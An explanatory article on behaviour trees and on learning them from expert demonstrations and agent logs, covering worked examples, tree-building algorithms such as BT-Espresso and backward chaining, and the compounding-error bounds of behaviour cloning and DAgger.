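# Distilling a fixed behaviour tree from expert demonstrations and logs: what can be verified, and what happens in novel situations

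## Behaviour trees, demonstrations and logs

A behaviour tree is a tree of checks and actions that repeatedly selects what a robot, a game character or a software agent does next. Game programmers developed behaviour trees for characters that no player controls, because they wanted pieces of behaviour they could write once, test separately and reuse. Roboticists adopted them for much the same reason. Engineers can design a tree by hand, but software can also build one from recordings of a person doing the task or from a working agent's logs. The owners may then freeze the tree, read it, test it, prove some of its properties and deploy it. Once frozen, the tree contains only what came from the recordings or logs and from its builders.

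A behaviour tree is a policy, meaning any rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. A neural network that turns camera images into motor commands is also a policy.

### Ticks and nodes

The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the classical definition of a behaviour tree. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down through the branches from left to right at a fixed frequency. A node runs only if the tick reaches it, and it immediately returns Success if it has achieved its goal, Failure if it cannot, or Running if it is still working.

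The leaves of the tree are conditions and actions. A condition node checks a fact about the state, such as whether the gripper is holding something, and returns Success or Failure but never Running. An action node performs a task and usually needs many ticks to finish.

The inner nodes determine which of their children are ticked. A sequence ticks its children in order, stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running, and returns that status to its own parent. It returns Success only when every child has succeeded. A fallback also ticks its children in order, but it stops at the first one that returns Success or Running, and it returns Failure only when every child has failed. Two other types are less common. A parallel node ticks all its children and needs a set number of them to succeed. A decorator has a single child and either changes the status that child returns or limits its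 attempts, for instance by giving up after a fixed number of failures.

Every tick starts at the root, so while an action is running, the tree keeps rechecking the conditions to the left of that action. If one of them changes, the tick takes a different path through the tree and the action stops. Roboticists call this property reactivity.

### A robot that clears a table

Take an invented example. A robot has to clear a table by dropping everything on it into a bin, and the lid of the bin opens when the robot sends a radio command. Names with a question mark are conditions, the others are actions:

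```
Fallback
├── AllInBin?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Holding?
    │   └── PickItem
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── BinOpen?
    │   └── OpenBin
    └── DropInBin
```

On one line, the tree is Fallback(AllInBin?, Sequence(Fallback(Holding?, PickItem), Fallback(BinOpen?, OpenBin), DropInBin)).

The small pairs in the middle follow a pattern that Colledanchise and Ögren recommend. Each pair puts a condition before an action, under a fallback, so that the robot acts only if the desired fact is not yet true. Without the condition, a reader of the tree cannot tell whether an action called Unlock Door returns Success when the door is already unlocked, or tries to turn the key further and fails.

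At the start the table is untouched, the gripper is empty and the lid is shut. The first tick goes to AllInBin?, which answers Failure, so the root tries its second child, the sequence. There the tick reaches Holding?, which also fails, and then PickItem, which sets the arm moving and answers Running. That answer passes up through the inner fallback and the sequence to the root, and the tick is over without having reached BinOpen? at all. The same thing happens at every tick until the gripper closes on a cup. If each action finishes between two ticks, the run up to the first item in the bin looks like this:

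| Situation when the tick starts | Leaves that the tick reaches, with their answers |
|---|---|
| Table untouched, gripper empty, lid shut | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Failure; PickItem Running |
| Cup in the gripper, lid shut | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Success; BinOpen? Failure; OpenBin Running |
| Cup in the gripper, lid open | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Success; BinOpen? Success; DropInBin Running |
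| Cup in the bin, other items on the table | AllInBin? Failure; Holding? Failure; PickItem Running |

DropInBin never returns Success in this run. Once the cup has left the fingers, Holding? fails, and the tick goes to PickItem before it reaches DropInBin. A faster gripper might release the cup within a single tick. DropInBin would then return Success, and so would the sequence and the root, even with most of the items still on the table. Success at the root therefore does not guarantee a clear table, so the program that sends the ticks has to keep sending them.

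The tree handles some interruptions without special rules. If somebody takes the cup out of the gripper while the lid is opening, Holding? fails at the next tick, OpenBin no longer receives the tick, and the robot goes back to picking. If the lid falls shut too early, BinOpen? fails and the robot sends the radio command again.

The order of the children matters, though, and a wrong order can be hard to spot on paper. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must carry a cube to a delivery point. To place the cube, the robot must be at the delivery point and have the cube in hand. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point, sets off to fetch the cube, fails the location check as soon as it moves, and turns back, repeating this indefinitely. The table-clearing tree could develop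 a milder version of this fault. If BinOpen? came before Holding? and the lid shut by itself after a few seconds, the robot would break off every grasp that took longer than the lid stayed open.

### Decision trees and state machines

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions with an action at the end of each path. It picks one action for each input and has no Running status. A decision tree for the same robot would check whether everything is in the bin, then whether the gripper holds something, then whether the lid is open, and it would pick the same actions as the behaviour tree in all the situations above. If PickItem fails, a behaviour tree can try a second kind of grasp as the next child of the same fallback. A decision tree can't respond to the failure this way because its actions, which are its leaves, don't return a result. As Colledanchise and Ögren put it, no information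 flows out of the leaves.

In *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) treat each controller as a function *f* from the sequence of inputs so far, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ, to an action. They call a controller reactive if its action depends only on the latest input, so that *f*(*x*₀, …, *x*ₙ) = *r*(*x*ₙ) for some fixed map *r*. If the actions' return values count as part of the input, plain behaviour trees and plain decision trees can each express exactly the reactive controllers. This is useful for learning trees from data, because decision-tree learning is familiar and a decision tree converts easily into a behaviour tree.

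A finite state machine, by contrast, consists of a set of states, each with an action, and transitions triggered by inputs. The machine is always in exactly one state and continues from there, so its past affects what it does next. A simple state machine can do A until it succeeds and then do B for ever. A plain behaviour tree can't do this, because if it selects A on some input, it selects A whenever that input comes back, whether or not A has succeeded in the meantime.

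Designers can give a tree some memory, either with nodes that skip children which have already succeeded or with a variable that the tree writes and later reads. Colledanchise and Ögren regard memory nodes as shorthand, since extra conditions can imitate them. Biggar and colleagues show that these extra conditions add to what a tree can do, but make it harder to read. Their example is the rule "if have opened door, walk through". A reader who sees a robot in front of an open door cannot tell from this rule what the robot will do without knowing who opened the door.

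This matters for trees built from recordings. A person clearing the table might press the radio button twice, see no movement and carry the cup to another bin. BinOpen? returns Failure both before the first press and after the second, so a tree with only the conditions above cannot reproduce what the person did. Somebody has to add a condition that counts the attempts or hide the counting inside OpenBin.

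Whether behaviour trees are better than state machines in practice depends on what one measures. Iovino and colleagues ran both on the same mobile robot task with the same low-level skills, in simulation and on a real robot, and found that the robot behaved the same way under either. The two differed in upkeep. A simple state machine for the task had 5 nodes and 4 transitions, and making it react to disturbances increased this to 6 nodes and 18 transitions, while the tree was reactive from the start. Adding a docking step took eight elementary edits in the tree and five in the state machine, while adding a safer way of approaching an object took two in the tree and four in the state machine. But an edit to the tree affects one parent node, while an edit to the state machine may require the engineer to check every other state. Iovino and colleagues also found that, despite its reputation for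 being easy to read, a behaviour tree takes more training to follow, because it may jump to any of its branches at any tick, while an operator watching a state machine can see which actions may come next.

### Three sources of data

A demonstration is a recorded series of states and actions from an expert doing the task. Distillation turns the behaviour of an expert or a neural network, or a body of records, into a smaller explicit policy, here a tree. The tree is static if its structure and rules do not change during use. A static tree still reacts, since different ticks can take different branches.

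Iovino, Doğan and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution*, list three ways of giving a robot demonstrations: moving its arm by hand, steering it by remote control, or tracking a person's movements with sensors. They used the first to teach a robot to put a banana in a bowl. A person guided the arm through the task three times, with the objects in different positions, and selected each action from a short menu: pick, place (accurate to within 3 centimetres) or drop (within 10 centimetres, for tasks such as throwing things into a bin). From the repetitions, software determined that the drop position depended on the bowl's location and was not a fixed point in the room. With a single demonstration, the robot would only have copied the movement. *Video-to-BT* (2025) derives the subtasks of an assembly job from a video of a person doing it.

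In the banana experiment, the engineers had defined each available action beforehand, along with the conditions that must hold before and after it. The recordings determined only how these actions and conditions were combined. A tree built this way can test only for conditions that someone has defined in advance.

Builders who have only a fixed set of demonstrations are limited to what the expert happened to show. If the lid opened promptly in all twenty recordings of the table-clearing task, the builders have no example of a lid that sticks.

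If the expert can answer further questions, the builders can run a half-finished tree, watch it get into trouble, and ask what the expert would have done at that point. A human expert's time limits how often they can do this, while a neural network needs only computation to answer. The robot of Iovino, Doğan and colleagues also asks a person questions, but it does so when the tree is already in use, only to find out which of two bananas is meant, and the answer doesn't change the tree's rules.

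Logs, or traces, are records of what an agent did while it was deployed or running in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). They are usually not made for teaching, and they mix clean successes with retries, detours and failures. They are more informative than demonstrations in one respect, because they show what happened after something went wrong. But they are also harder to learn from. A failed run does not show what the right action would have been, and a successful run may include steps that contributed nothing. *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) builds the branches of its tree from successful runs of language-model agents and uses unsafe runs to derive checks that block dangerous actions.

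### What a frozen tree is for

The usual alternative to a behaviour tree is a policy that nobody can read. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks that map images directly to movements have no explicit representation of the task's logic, which makes it difficult to verify a safety constraint or add a rule such as "retry if the grasp fails". A program can analyse a behaviour tree before the robot moves. Engineers can test a branch on its own and replace it without changing the rest, and they can prove that the tree has some properties in every state of a model of the world. In 2017, the robot maker Rethink Robotics released software that built a behaviour tree from a user's demonstration and let the user inspect and adjust any part of it.

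The format doesn't guarantee any of this. Iovino, Doğan and colleagues mention a tree for the strategy game StarCraft whose makers stored recorded action sequences in it directly. It had more than 50,000 nodes, and few people would find it readable. The conditions are another weak point. A tree receives only yes-or-no summaries of the world, and Biggar and colleagues note that these may be wrong. Moon and Cohen, in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, add that such conditions are hard even to define over raw images or language. If a dark lid registers as an open bin on camera, the table-clearing tree will follow its rules correctly and drop the cup on the lid.

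A frozen tree may also lack the logic to handle a new situation. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, a review of 31 studies on adapting behaviour trees, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) observe that a classical tree must in many cases already contain the logic for adapting, as a condition, a fallback branch or a recovery routine. They conclude that reactivity and modularity are not enough when a robot has to reinterpret its mission, reason under uncertainty or restructure its behaviour as it runs. The table-clearing robot copes with a stolen cup because the Holding? condition happens to cover that case. Its tree has no condition for a full bin or for a telephone left among the cups, but it will still return a status at the next tick. The remaining questions are what a frozen tree does when the world differs from the recordings, and how much of that can be known in advance.

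## How a tree is built from demonstrations

A frozen tree's behaviour in a new situation depends partly on how its builders turned the recordings into branches. Some builders copy every recorded run into the tree as a branch. Others fit a decision tree to the recorded states and actions and convert it into a behaviour tree. Others use the recordings to work out what each action needs and achieves, then chain the actions backwards from the goal. All three methods depend on a designer, who chooses which facts the software tracks and often supplies the actions and some numerical thresholds.

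### Copying recordings into branches

In *Building Behavior Trees from Observations in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2015), Robertson and Watson built a tree from expert play in StarCraft. Iovino, Doğan and colleagues cite this tree for its size. The data came from 389 matches between expert players, each seen from both sides, which gave 778 recordings. Each recording is a series of pairs of what the player could observe and what the player did, limited to strategic commands such as putting up a building or training a unit. Besides the recordings, Robertson and Watson gave the software only a measure of similarity, which rated two actions 1 if they had the same name and 0 if not. The software had no goal, no score and no description of what an action requires or achieves.

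The first version of the tree is a plain copy. The actions of each recording become the children of one sequence, and all the sequences become the children of one fallback. This fallback picks a branch at random, or takes the one whose stored observations are most similar to the current state of the game. The software then shrinks the copy in repeated rounds:

1. It turns each sequence into a string with one character per action and passes the strings to GLAM2, a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA. A match may have missing or extra characters.
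2. It drops every match that scores below a threshold, which the designer sets.
3. It merges the remaining matches into one new sequence. Where five of them train a worker and two train a soldier, the merged node keeps both actions with their counts.
4. It connects the earlier part of each branch to the new sequence. After that sequence it adds a fallback, which chooses among the later parts by their similarity to the current game.

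The rounds stop when no pattern reaches the threshold. In the experiment, they reduced the tree from 218,832 nodes to 71,294, a factor of about three, although Robertson and Watson call this a reduction of almost two orders of magnitude in their conclusion.

Each recording added about 280 nodes on average before merging and still accounted for about 90 afterwards. The tree grows with every recording because it stores what the players did, with little information about which differences mattered. If a person clears a cup and then a plate from a table in one recording, but takes the plate first in the next, the copied tree has two branches where one rule would be enough. Five objects can be cleared in 120 different orders. Merging helps where the recorded actions agree, as in the opening moves of StarCraft, which the software always found early on. It can also put an out-of-order action under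 a parallel node, but Robertson and Watson concede that their method misses most actions that can be done in any order.

Robertson and Watson did not test the tree in play, because it issued only strategic commands and could not control individual units. It would probably have reacted poorly to a change of circumstances. If a player in one recording responds to a surprise attack, the branch includes the response as an ordinary step in the sequence, with no condition to trigger it when an attack comes at another time. They recognise this weakness and propose deriving conditions from what players observed before each recurring pattern.

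### Fitting a decision tree

Game designers often want a draft that they can edit. In *Trained Behavior Trees*, Sagredo Olivenza, Gómez Martín and colleagues (2019) had a designer play a computer-controlled character in a training session, then generated a behaviour tree from the traces for the designer to fine-tune. *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps from traces to tree. The software fits a decision tree that maps the state of the game to the character's action, splits it into rules, simplifies them and translates them into a behaviour tree. The designer still has to adjust the parameters before the character is ready for use.

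The fitting step uses a table with one row for each recorded moment. The columns hold the features, the facts about the state that the designer chose to record, and the last column holds the expert's action. A learning algorithm such as CART finds the question about the features that best separates the actions, splits the rows by the answer, and repeats this on each part. A common measure for choosing a split is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of rows with action *k*. A group whose rows all have the same action scores 0, and a group divided equally between two actions scores 0.5. The expert can also be a neural network, as in the method VIPER.

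For an example, suppose that the lid of the table-clearing robot's bin shuts by itself after a while, and that a light on the bin flashes shortly before. In the recordings, the person sends the radio command again whenever the light flashes, and stops recording when the table is clear. With three features, the algorithm could produce this decision tree:

```
Holding?
├── no:  PickItem
└── yes: BinOpen?
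         ├── no:  OpenBin
         └── yes: LightFlashes?
                  ├── yes: OpenBin
                  └── no:  DropInBin
```

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that every decision tree has an equivalent behaviour tree, meaning that the same answers lead to the same action in both. A question P that leads to X on yes and to Y on no becomes Fallback(Sequence(P, X), Y). This equivalence holds only if X never returns Failure, because a failure would make the fallback go on to Y.

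French, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a different route with BT-Espresso, an algorithm that collects all the paths to the same action. Wathieu, Groechel and colleagues (2022), in *RE:BT-Espresso*, set out the procedure and extend it. Each path from the root to an action is a list of conditions that must all hold, and where several paths lead to the same action, any one of them is enough. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the example gives three rules:

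```
PickItem   if  ¬Holding
OpenBin    if  (Holding ∧ ¬BinOpen) ∨ (Holding ∧ BinOpen ∧ LightFlashes)
DropInBin  if  Holding ∧ BinOpen ∧ ¬LightFlashes
```

The algorithm passes these rules to Espresso, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that simplifies logical expressions. In the second half of the OpenBin rule, BinOpen is superfluous, because the robot should send the command with the lid shut too. The rule becomes (Holding ∧ ¬BinOpen) ∨ (Holding ∧ LightFlashes). The 2022 version also moves the shared condition to the front, which leaves Holding ∧ (¬BinOpen ∨ LightFlashes). Each "and" then becomes a sequence, each "or" a fallback, and each "not" an inverter, which is a decorator that swaps Success and Failure:

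```
Parallel
├── Sequence
│   ├── Inverter(Holding?)
│   └── PickItem
├── Sequence
│   ├── Holding?
│   ├── Fallback
│   │   ├── Inverter(BinOpen?)
│   │   └── LightFlashes?
│   └── OpenBin
└── Sequence
    ├── Holding?
    ├── BinOpen?
    ├── Inverter(LightFlashes?)
    └── DropInBin
```

The parallel node ticks all three branches, but only one action can run at a time because the rules exclude one another. A tree built this way contains only a rule for each action, with no goal. Its size depends on how many distinctions the rules make, so further recordings that fit the same rules would add no nodes.

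Demonstrations sometimes contain different actions under the same conditions. If a leaf of the decision tree holds ten PickItem rows and eight OpenBin rows, BT-Espresso keeps PickItem and discards OpenBin. RE:BT-Espresso keeps every action whose count is at least (1 − δ) times the largest count. With δ = 0.3, the setting used in the experiments, it keeps both actions and the user chooses between them. RE:BT-Espresso can also add a column for the expert's most recent different action, which lets it recognise fixed sequences of actions and loops. The resulting branches are only suggestions, because they would conflict with the rest of the tree if the software attached them without a person checking.

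Wathieu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated experts. They generated behaviour trees at random, ran each simulation for 20,000 time steps, fitted new trees to the logs and counted the edits needed to turn the new trees into the originals. For 234 subtrees, RE:BT-Espresso came closer to the original than BT-Espresso in 54 cases, tied in 178 and did worse in 2. Its simplifications removed a median of 7.82 per cent of the nodes. The edit counts measure differences in structure and do not show how either tree would act under changed conditions. The simulator also set the features to new random values at every step, so the logs covered far more combinations than a person clearing a table would produce.

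The original BT-Espresso ran on a mobile robot with an arm in a house-cleaning task. Gustavsson and colleagues object that its actions had fixed frames of reference, so the same "place" action could not be reused in different situations. They also say that the method does not use knowledge about the actions, so it cannot produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, even if the situation requires it.

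Later work on this route has mostly focused on the simplification step. *Learning Behavior Trees From Planning Experts Using Decision Tree and Logic Factorization* (2023) adds factorisation, the kind of rewriting that moved Holding to the front of the OpenBin rule. In *Beyond Predefined Actions*, Cáceres Domínguez, Schaffernicht and Stoyanov (2025) explain that simplification matters because a decision tree often has to test the same condition at several depths to describe reactive behaviour, which makes the converted tree large and hard to read. Gugliermo, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) also use behaviour trees as a readable intermediate step between execution traces and a planning domain, which is a formal description of the actions that planning software can use. Their method lets planning experts take part in the learning.

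### Chaining backwards from the goal

A planner can work from the goal, each action's effects (postconditions) and what must be true before the action (preconditions), without a rule for every state. Two short invented recordings are enough to derive the table-clearing tree in this way. Each starts with a single cup on the table, an empty gripper and a shut lid. In the second, the lid falls shut again as the cup lands.

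| Recording | True before | Action | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nothing | PickItem | Holding |
| First | Holding | OpenBin | Holding, BinOpen |
| First | Holding, BinOpen | DropInBin | AllInBin, BinOpen |
| Second | nothing | OpenBin | BinOpen |
| Second | BinOpen | PickItem | Holding, BinOpen |
| Second | Holding, BinOpen | DropInBin | AllInBin |

The goal is every fact that is true at the end of both recordings, which is only AllInBin. An action's effects are the facts it turns from false to true both times: Holding for PickItem, BinOpen for OpenBin and AllInBin for DropInBin. Its preconditions are the facts true before the action both times. DropInBin has two, Holding and BinOpen, while PickItem and OpenBin have none.

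Backward chaining starts with the goal as a single condition, AllInBin?. Only DropInBin makes it true, so the condition gets a fallback with that action and its preconditions as the second child:

```
Fallback(AllInBin?, Sequence(Holding?, BinOpen?, DropInBin))
```

PickItem makes Holding true and OpenBin makes BinOpen true, and the same step applied to these two conditions completes the tree:

```
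Fallback(AllInBin?, Sequence(Fallback(Holding?, PickItem), Fallback(BinOpen?, OpenBin), DropInBin))
```

With only the first recording, the procedure would have made holding something a precondition for opening the bin and treated an open lid as part of the goal. The second recording corrects both errors. But the two recordings don't determine whether Holding? or BinOpen? should come first, because the person did the steps in both orders. The order matters if the lid shuts by itself.

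The tree can also handle several items on the table, which neither recording shows. AllInBin? is still false after the first drop, so the robot picks up the next item. The effect inferred for DropInBin, that everything is now in the bin, is wrong for every item except the last, but this does no harm here because the program keeps sending ticks.

Gustavsson and colleagues use backward chaining on a real robot arm, but their designer writes the preconditions and postconditions in advance. Picking requires an open gripper, and placing requires the object in the gripper. The designer also lists the objects that matter, the pairs of facts that cannot both be true, and the tolerances for "place" and "drop", here 5 and 10 centimetres. The recordings supply the rest, in four steps:

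1. A person demonstrates the task as in the banana experiment, and at each action the software stores the position of the gripper relative to every relevant object.
2. The software groups similar actions from different recordings. It gives each group a score of *n*/*r*, where *n* is the number of points and *r* the largest distance between a point and the centre. If a cube always ends up in a box that moves about, the points lie close together relative to the box and far apart relative to the robot's base, so the box becomes the frame of reference.
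3. It goes through each recording from the end to the start and collects the postconditions as the goal. If one action always comes before another, the effects of the earlier one become preconditions of the later one. If the order varies, the software drops the constraint.
4. A planner expands the goal into a tree. It runs in a simulator in which every leaf fails once, so that the planner has to add a way of dealing with each failure before the real robot moves.

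When two actions can make the same fact true, the planner chooses the one that takes less effort. For example, it opens the gripper directly instead of placing an object somewhere.

Putting a cube in a box took a tree of 16 nodes. One recording was enough to build a tree, but the robot needed three to follow the box to a new position, because the grouping step needs at least three points. Stacking two towers took 101 nodes. Sorting cubes into marked places in a larger box took 603, although the order did not matter. The recordings covered only a few of the possible orders, so if one step happened to come before another in all of them, that order became a requirement. Another recording can therefore shrink this kind of tree by contradicting an accidental order. It can also enlarge the tree if it ends in a new arrangement, because each final arrangement counts as a separate goal with its own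 subtree.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle was harder because it requires the same move at different stages. The smallest disc goes on top of the medium one twice, first on the middle peg and later on the finished stack. If a program treats both moves as the same action, everything in between appears to happen both before and after that action, so the program discards the contradictory ordering constraints and gets stuck. Gustavsson and colleagues solved this by having the software split the move into two actions if its positions group well into two sets.

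They also asked 14 employees of ABB, which makes the robot, to demonstrate three times each how to stack three cubes and put a fourth in a box. They excluded two people who misunderstood the task and tried to trick the system. Seven of the other twelve chose suitable actions, and their trees succeeded in all five test runs. Four confused "place" and "drop", and their trees did less well. Those who had used "drop" for the tower got a tree with a loose test for success, so if somebody knocked the tower over and the cubes landed close together, the robot would treat the tower as finished. Correcting the labels by hand fixed these trees. For the last person, the software had defined the tower's position relative to the cube that belonged in the box, so when that cube moved, the robot tried to move the base of the tower and caused a collision. Gustavsson and colleagues warn that the success rates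 are only a rough indication because the precision of the camera system affected them.

Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2023) say in *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications* that the main weakness of this method is long tasks, because people find repeated demonstrations tedious and make mistakes. They suggest demonstrating only part of the task and finding the rest with an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines trees in simulation.

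### Learning the movements as well

In all these methods somebody has to define the actions before the learning starts. Two newer ones also take the movements from the recording, in the form of dynamic movement primitives. Such a primitive treats the gripper as if a spring pulled it towards a target and a damper slowed it down. For one coordinate, the equations have the form

τ*v̇* = *K*(*g* − *x*) − *Dv* + *F*(*s*),  τ*ẋ* = *v*,  τ*ṡ* = −α*s*

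where *x* is the position, *v* the velocity, *g* the target, *K* the stiffness of the spring, *D* the damping and τ the time scale. The force *F*(*s*) bends the path into the shape of the recorded movement and fades out as *s* decays, so that the spring alone settles the end point. An engineer can move the start or the target, and the path keeps roughly the same shape.

*CoBT* (Jain, Long and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree from a single recording, without a library of actions. It cuts the recording wherever the speed of the gripper changes markedly. At each cut it checks whether the gripper is open or closed, whether it is within 5 centimetres of an object, and whether the object has moved closer to another object or to its goal. The facts at the start of a piece become the preconditions of that movement, and the facts that have changed by the end become its effects. Each movement then gets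 a small tree that checks the effects first and runs the movement if any of them is missing.

The software nests these small trees in the order of the recording. For movements A₁ to A₃ with effects E₁ to E₃, the result is

```
Fallback(E₃, Sequence(Fallback(E₂, Sequence(Fallback(E₁, A₁), A₂)), A₃))
```

Applying this to the first recording of the table-clearing robot would put PickItem inside the branch for OpenBin. If somebody then took the cup while the lid was open, E₂ would be satisfied and the robot would try to drop a cup it no longer held. Jain and colleagues avoid this by adding to each movement's effects any earlier fact that the next movement still needs, which here is Holding.

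They assume that the software can observe everything relevant and that the world changes only through the robot's actions. The second table-clearing recording violates the latter assumption because the lid falls shut by itself. Given only that recording, the software would treat the lid's closing as an effect of DropInBin. The three state variables describe only the gripper and the positions of objects, so a designer would have to add another for a lid that opens by radio.

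In the experiments, a robot arm picked up and placed a cube, inserted one into a slot, wiped a board, opened a drawer and poured from one cup into another. It also carried out two longer tasks with trees that the software assembled from earlier ones. Jain and colleagues varied the starting positions within an area of 80 by 40 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in 128 of 140 runs. In another 50 runs they moved objects while the robot was working, and 48 succeeded. When an object is moved, the tree repeats the current movement until its effects hold. Jain and colleagues name errors in locating the objects as a dominant cause of the 12 failures in the undisturbed runs, and attribute four of the 12 to the limits of the robot's joints. In two pouring runs, the robot had to approach from the opposite side to the recording, and it hit something because the learned position of the cup was not reversed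 along with the path.

Ten people who had never programmed a robot by demonstration then recorded two of the tasks. One of their 20 recordings did not produce a usable tree, because the inferred effects of two consecutive movements contradicted each other. In another, the software failed to separate grasping the drawer handle from pulling it, and the resulting tree failed in two of five runs.

Cáceres Domínguez and colleagues combine movement primitives with the decision-tree approach. They filmed a person scooping up a tennis ball with a shovel and carrying it to one of two stations. The designer defined four yes-or-no features: whether the ball was at the start, whether each station was occupied, and whether an obstacle stood in front of the first station. The software splits the recording whenever a feature changes and fits a movement primitive to each piece. If the primitive's path differs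 from the recorded path by more than a set threshold, the software cuts the piece in half and tries again. The finished primitives serve as action labels for CART, and RE:BT-Espresso converts the resulting decision tree into a behaviour tree. This tree is somewhat harder to read, since a primitive is a set of fitted numbers without a natural name such as PickItem.

Trees built from a single recording succeeded in 84, 100 and 100 per cent of runs on the three variants of the task, with 25 runs each. The team then fitted one tree to all three recordings and changed the situation while the robot was lifting the object, for example by occupying the first station so that the robot had to switch to the second. The robot succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, including some with a rubber duck that had not appeared in the recordings. But every change led to a situation that one of the recordings already covered,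 so the test measured switching between known cases. The team did not evaluate disturbances during later movements, because the robot could only stop in response. The designer handled one such case, a ball falling off the shovel while being carried, by adding a feature that indicated whether the shovel was loaded and a branch that swept the table. The robot then recovered in all 20 trials.

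## States the expert never visited

Skilled people rarely drop things, so recordings of them rarely show a drop. A robot running a tree distilled from those recordings will eventually drop something and have to act in a state for which it has no example. This makes a second mistake more likely, which can take the robot even further from the recorded states. Distribution shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states encountered in use. In imitation, the robot's own mistakes cause much of this shift.

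### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It treats every recorded moment as a separate example and fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. BT-Espresso's first step is behaviour cloning with a decision tree as the policy, fitted to a table of states and actions.

This kind of fitting works well where predictions do not affect later inputs. Mislabelling one photograph, for example, does not make the next one harder to label. Steering does affect later inputs, as *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains with a racing game in which a program learns from a person's driving. The program soon drove off the road. Once the car had drifted towards the edge, the images on the screen no longer looked like the training images, and the steering got worse. The model was not too simple, because a linear rule is good enough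 for this task. Nor had it just memorised its examples, since its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. Those recordings could not reveal the fault because they also came from the person's driving.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, it is

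*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

where π\* is the expert's policy, π̂ is the copy and *T* is the number of steps in the task. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost of all *T* steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in a state taken at random from the expert's own runs.

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the copy can first err, and the other from the number of steps that error can affect. Until its first error, the copy does what the expert would do, so it visits the expert's states and ε applies. The probability that it errs during the run is therefore at most *T*ε. After that error it may be in states without examples, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum penalty of 1 at every remaining step. At most *T* steps remain, which gives *T* × *T*ε.

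Suppose a task has 100 steps and the copy has an error rate of 1 per cent. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The bound permits an excess cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. No policy can have a total cost above 100 in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

| Steps *T* | Chance of an error-free run | Expected errors if mistakes had no consequences, *T*ε | Excess cost permitted by the bound, *T*²ε | Highest possible cost |
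|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The worst case can occur when a copy always errs at the first step of a 100-step run but would agree with the expert in the other 99 states of the expert's run. Its error rate on the expert's states is 1 per cent, but if the first mistake is irreversible, it can incur the maximum loss at all 100 steps while the expert incurs none.

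A milder example is a program that writes a row of zeros and ones, working out each digit from the one before. A wrong digit makes every later digit wrong until a second error flips the row back. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in sequence prediction, *T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, which fits this example. With *T* = 100 digits and an error rate ε of 1 per cent, it gives about 29 wrong digits, compared with 1 if errors didn't affect later digits.

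More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller on a person's laps in the game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The kart did not fall off less often as they added laps, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., they trained a copy of an expert planning program, and the copy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the copy had no example of what to do right next to one.

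### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the copy make its mistakes:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the software stores every state it reaches. Optionally, the expert takes control for a fraction of the steps.
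3. The expert labels each of these states with the action that the expert would have chosen there. The software stores the labels but does not carry them out.
4. The software adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for *N* rounds, and the builders keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the kart drifts to the edge in one round, the next policy has examples of how to steer back. With one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Bagnell puts the plain copy at three to four falls per lap. In the Mario game, Ross and colleagues measured how far the character got in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger averaged 2,980 units when the copy alone was in control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert still took over occasionally. They suggest that the expert's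 interventions freed Mario when he was stuck and so produced more varied examples.

DAgger's guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies satisfies

*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε\_N + *O*(1)

The last term is a constant that does not grow with *T*. The error rate ε\_N is the lowest that any single policy of the chosen kind could achieve on the states collected over all the rounds. It can be higher than ε because those states include awkward ones that the expert never visited. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. For the table-clearing robot, an unnecessary radio command wastes only a moment, so its *u* is small. If *u* is 3 for the whole task, *T* is 100 and ε\_N is 0.01, the excess is 3 plus the constant. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the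 run, *u* is as large as *T*, and the excess again grows with the square of *T*.

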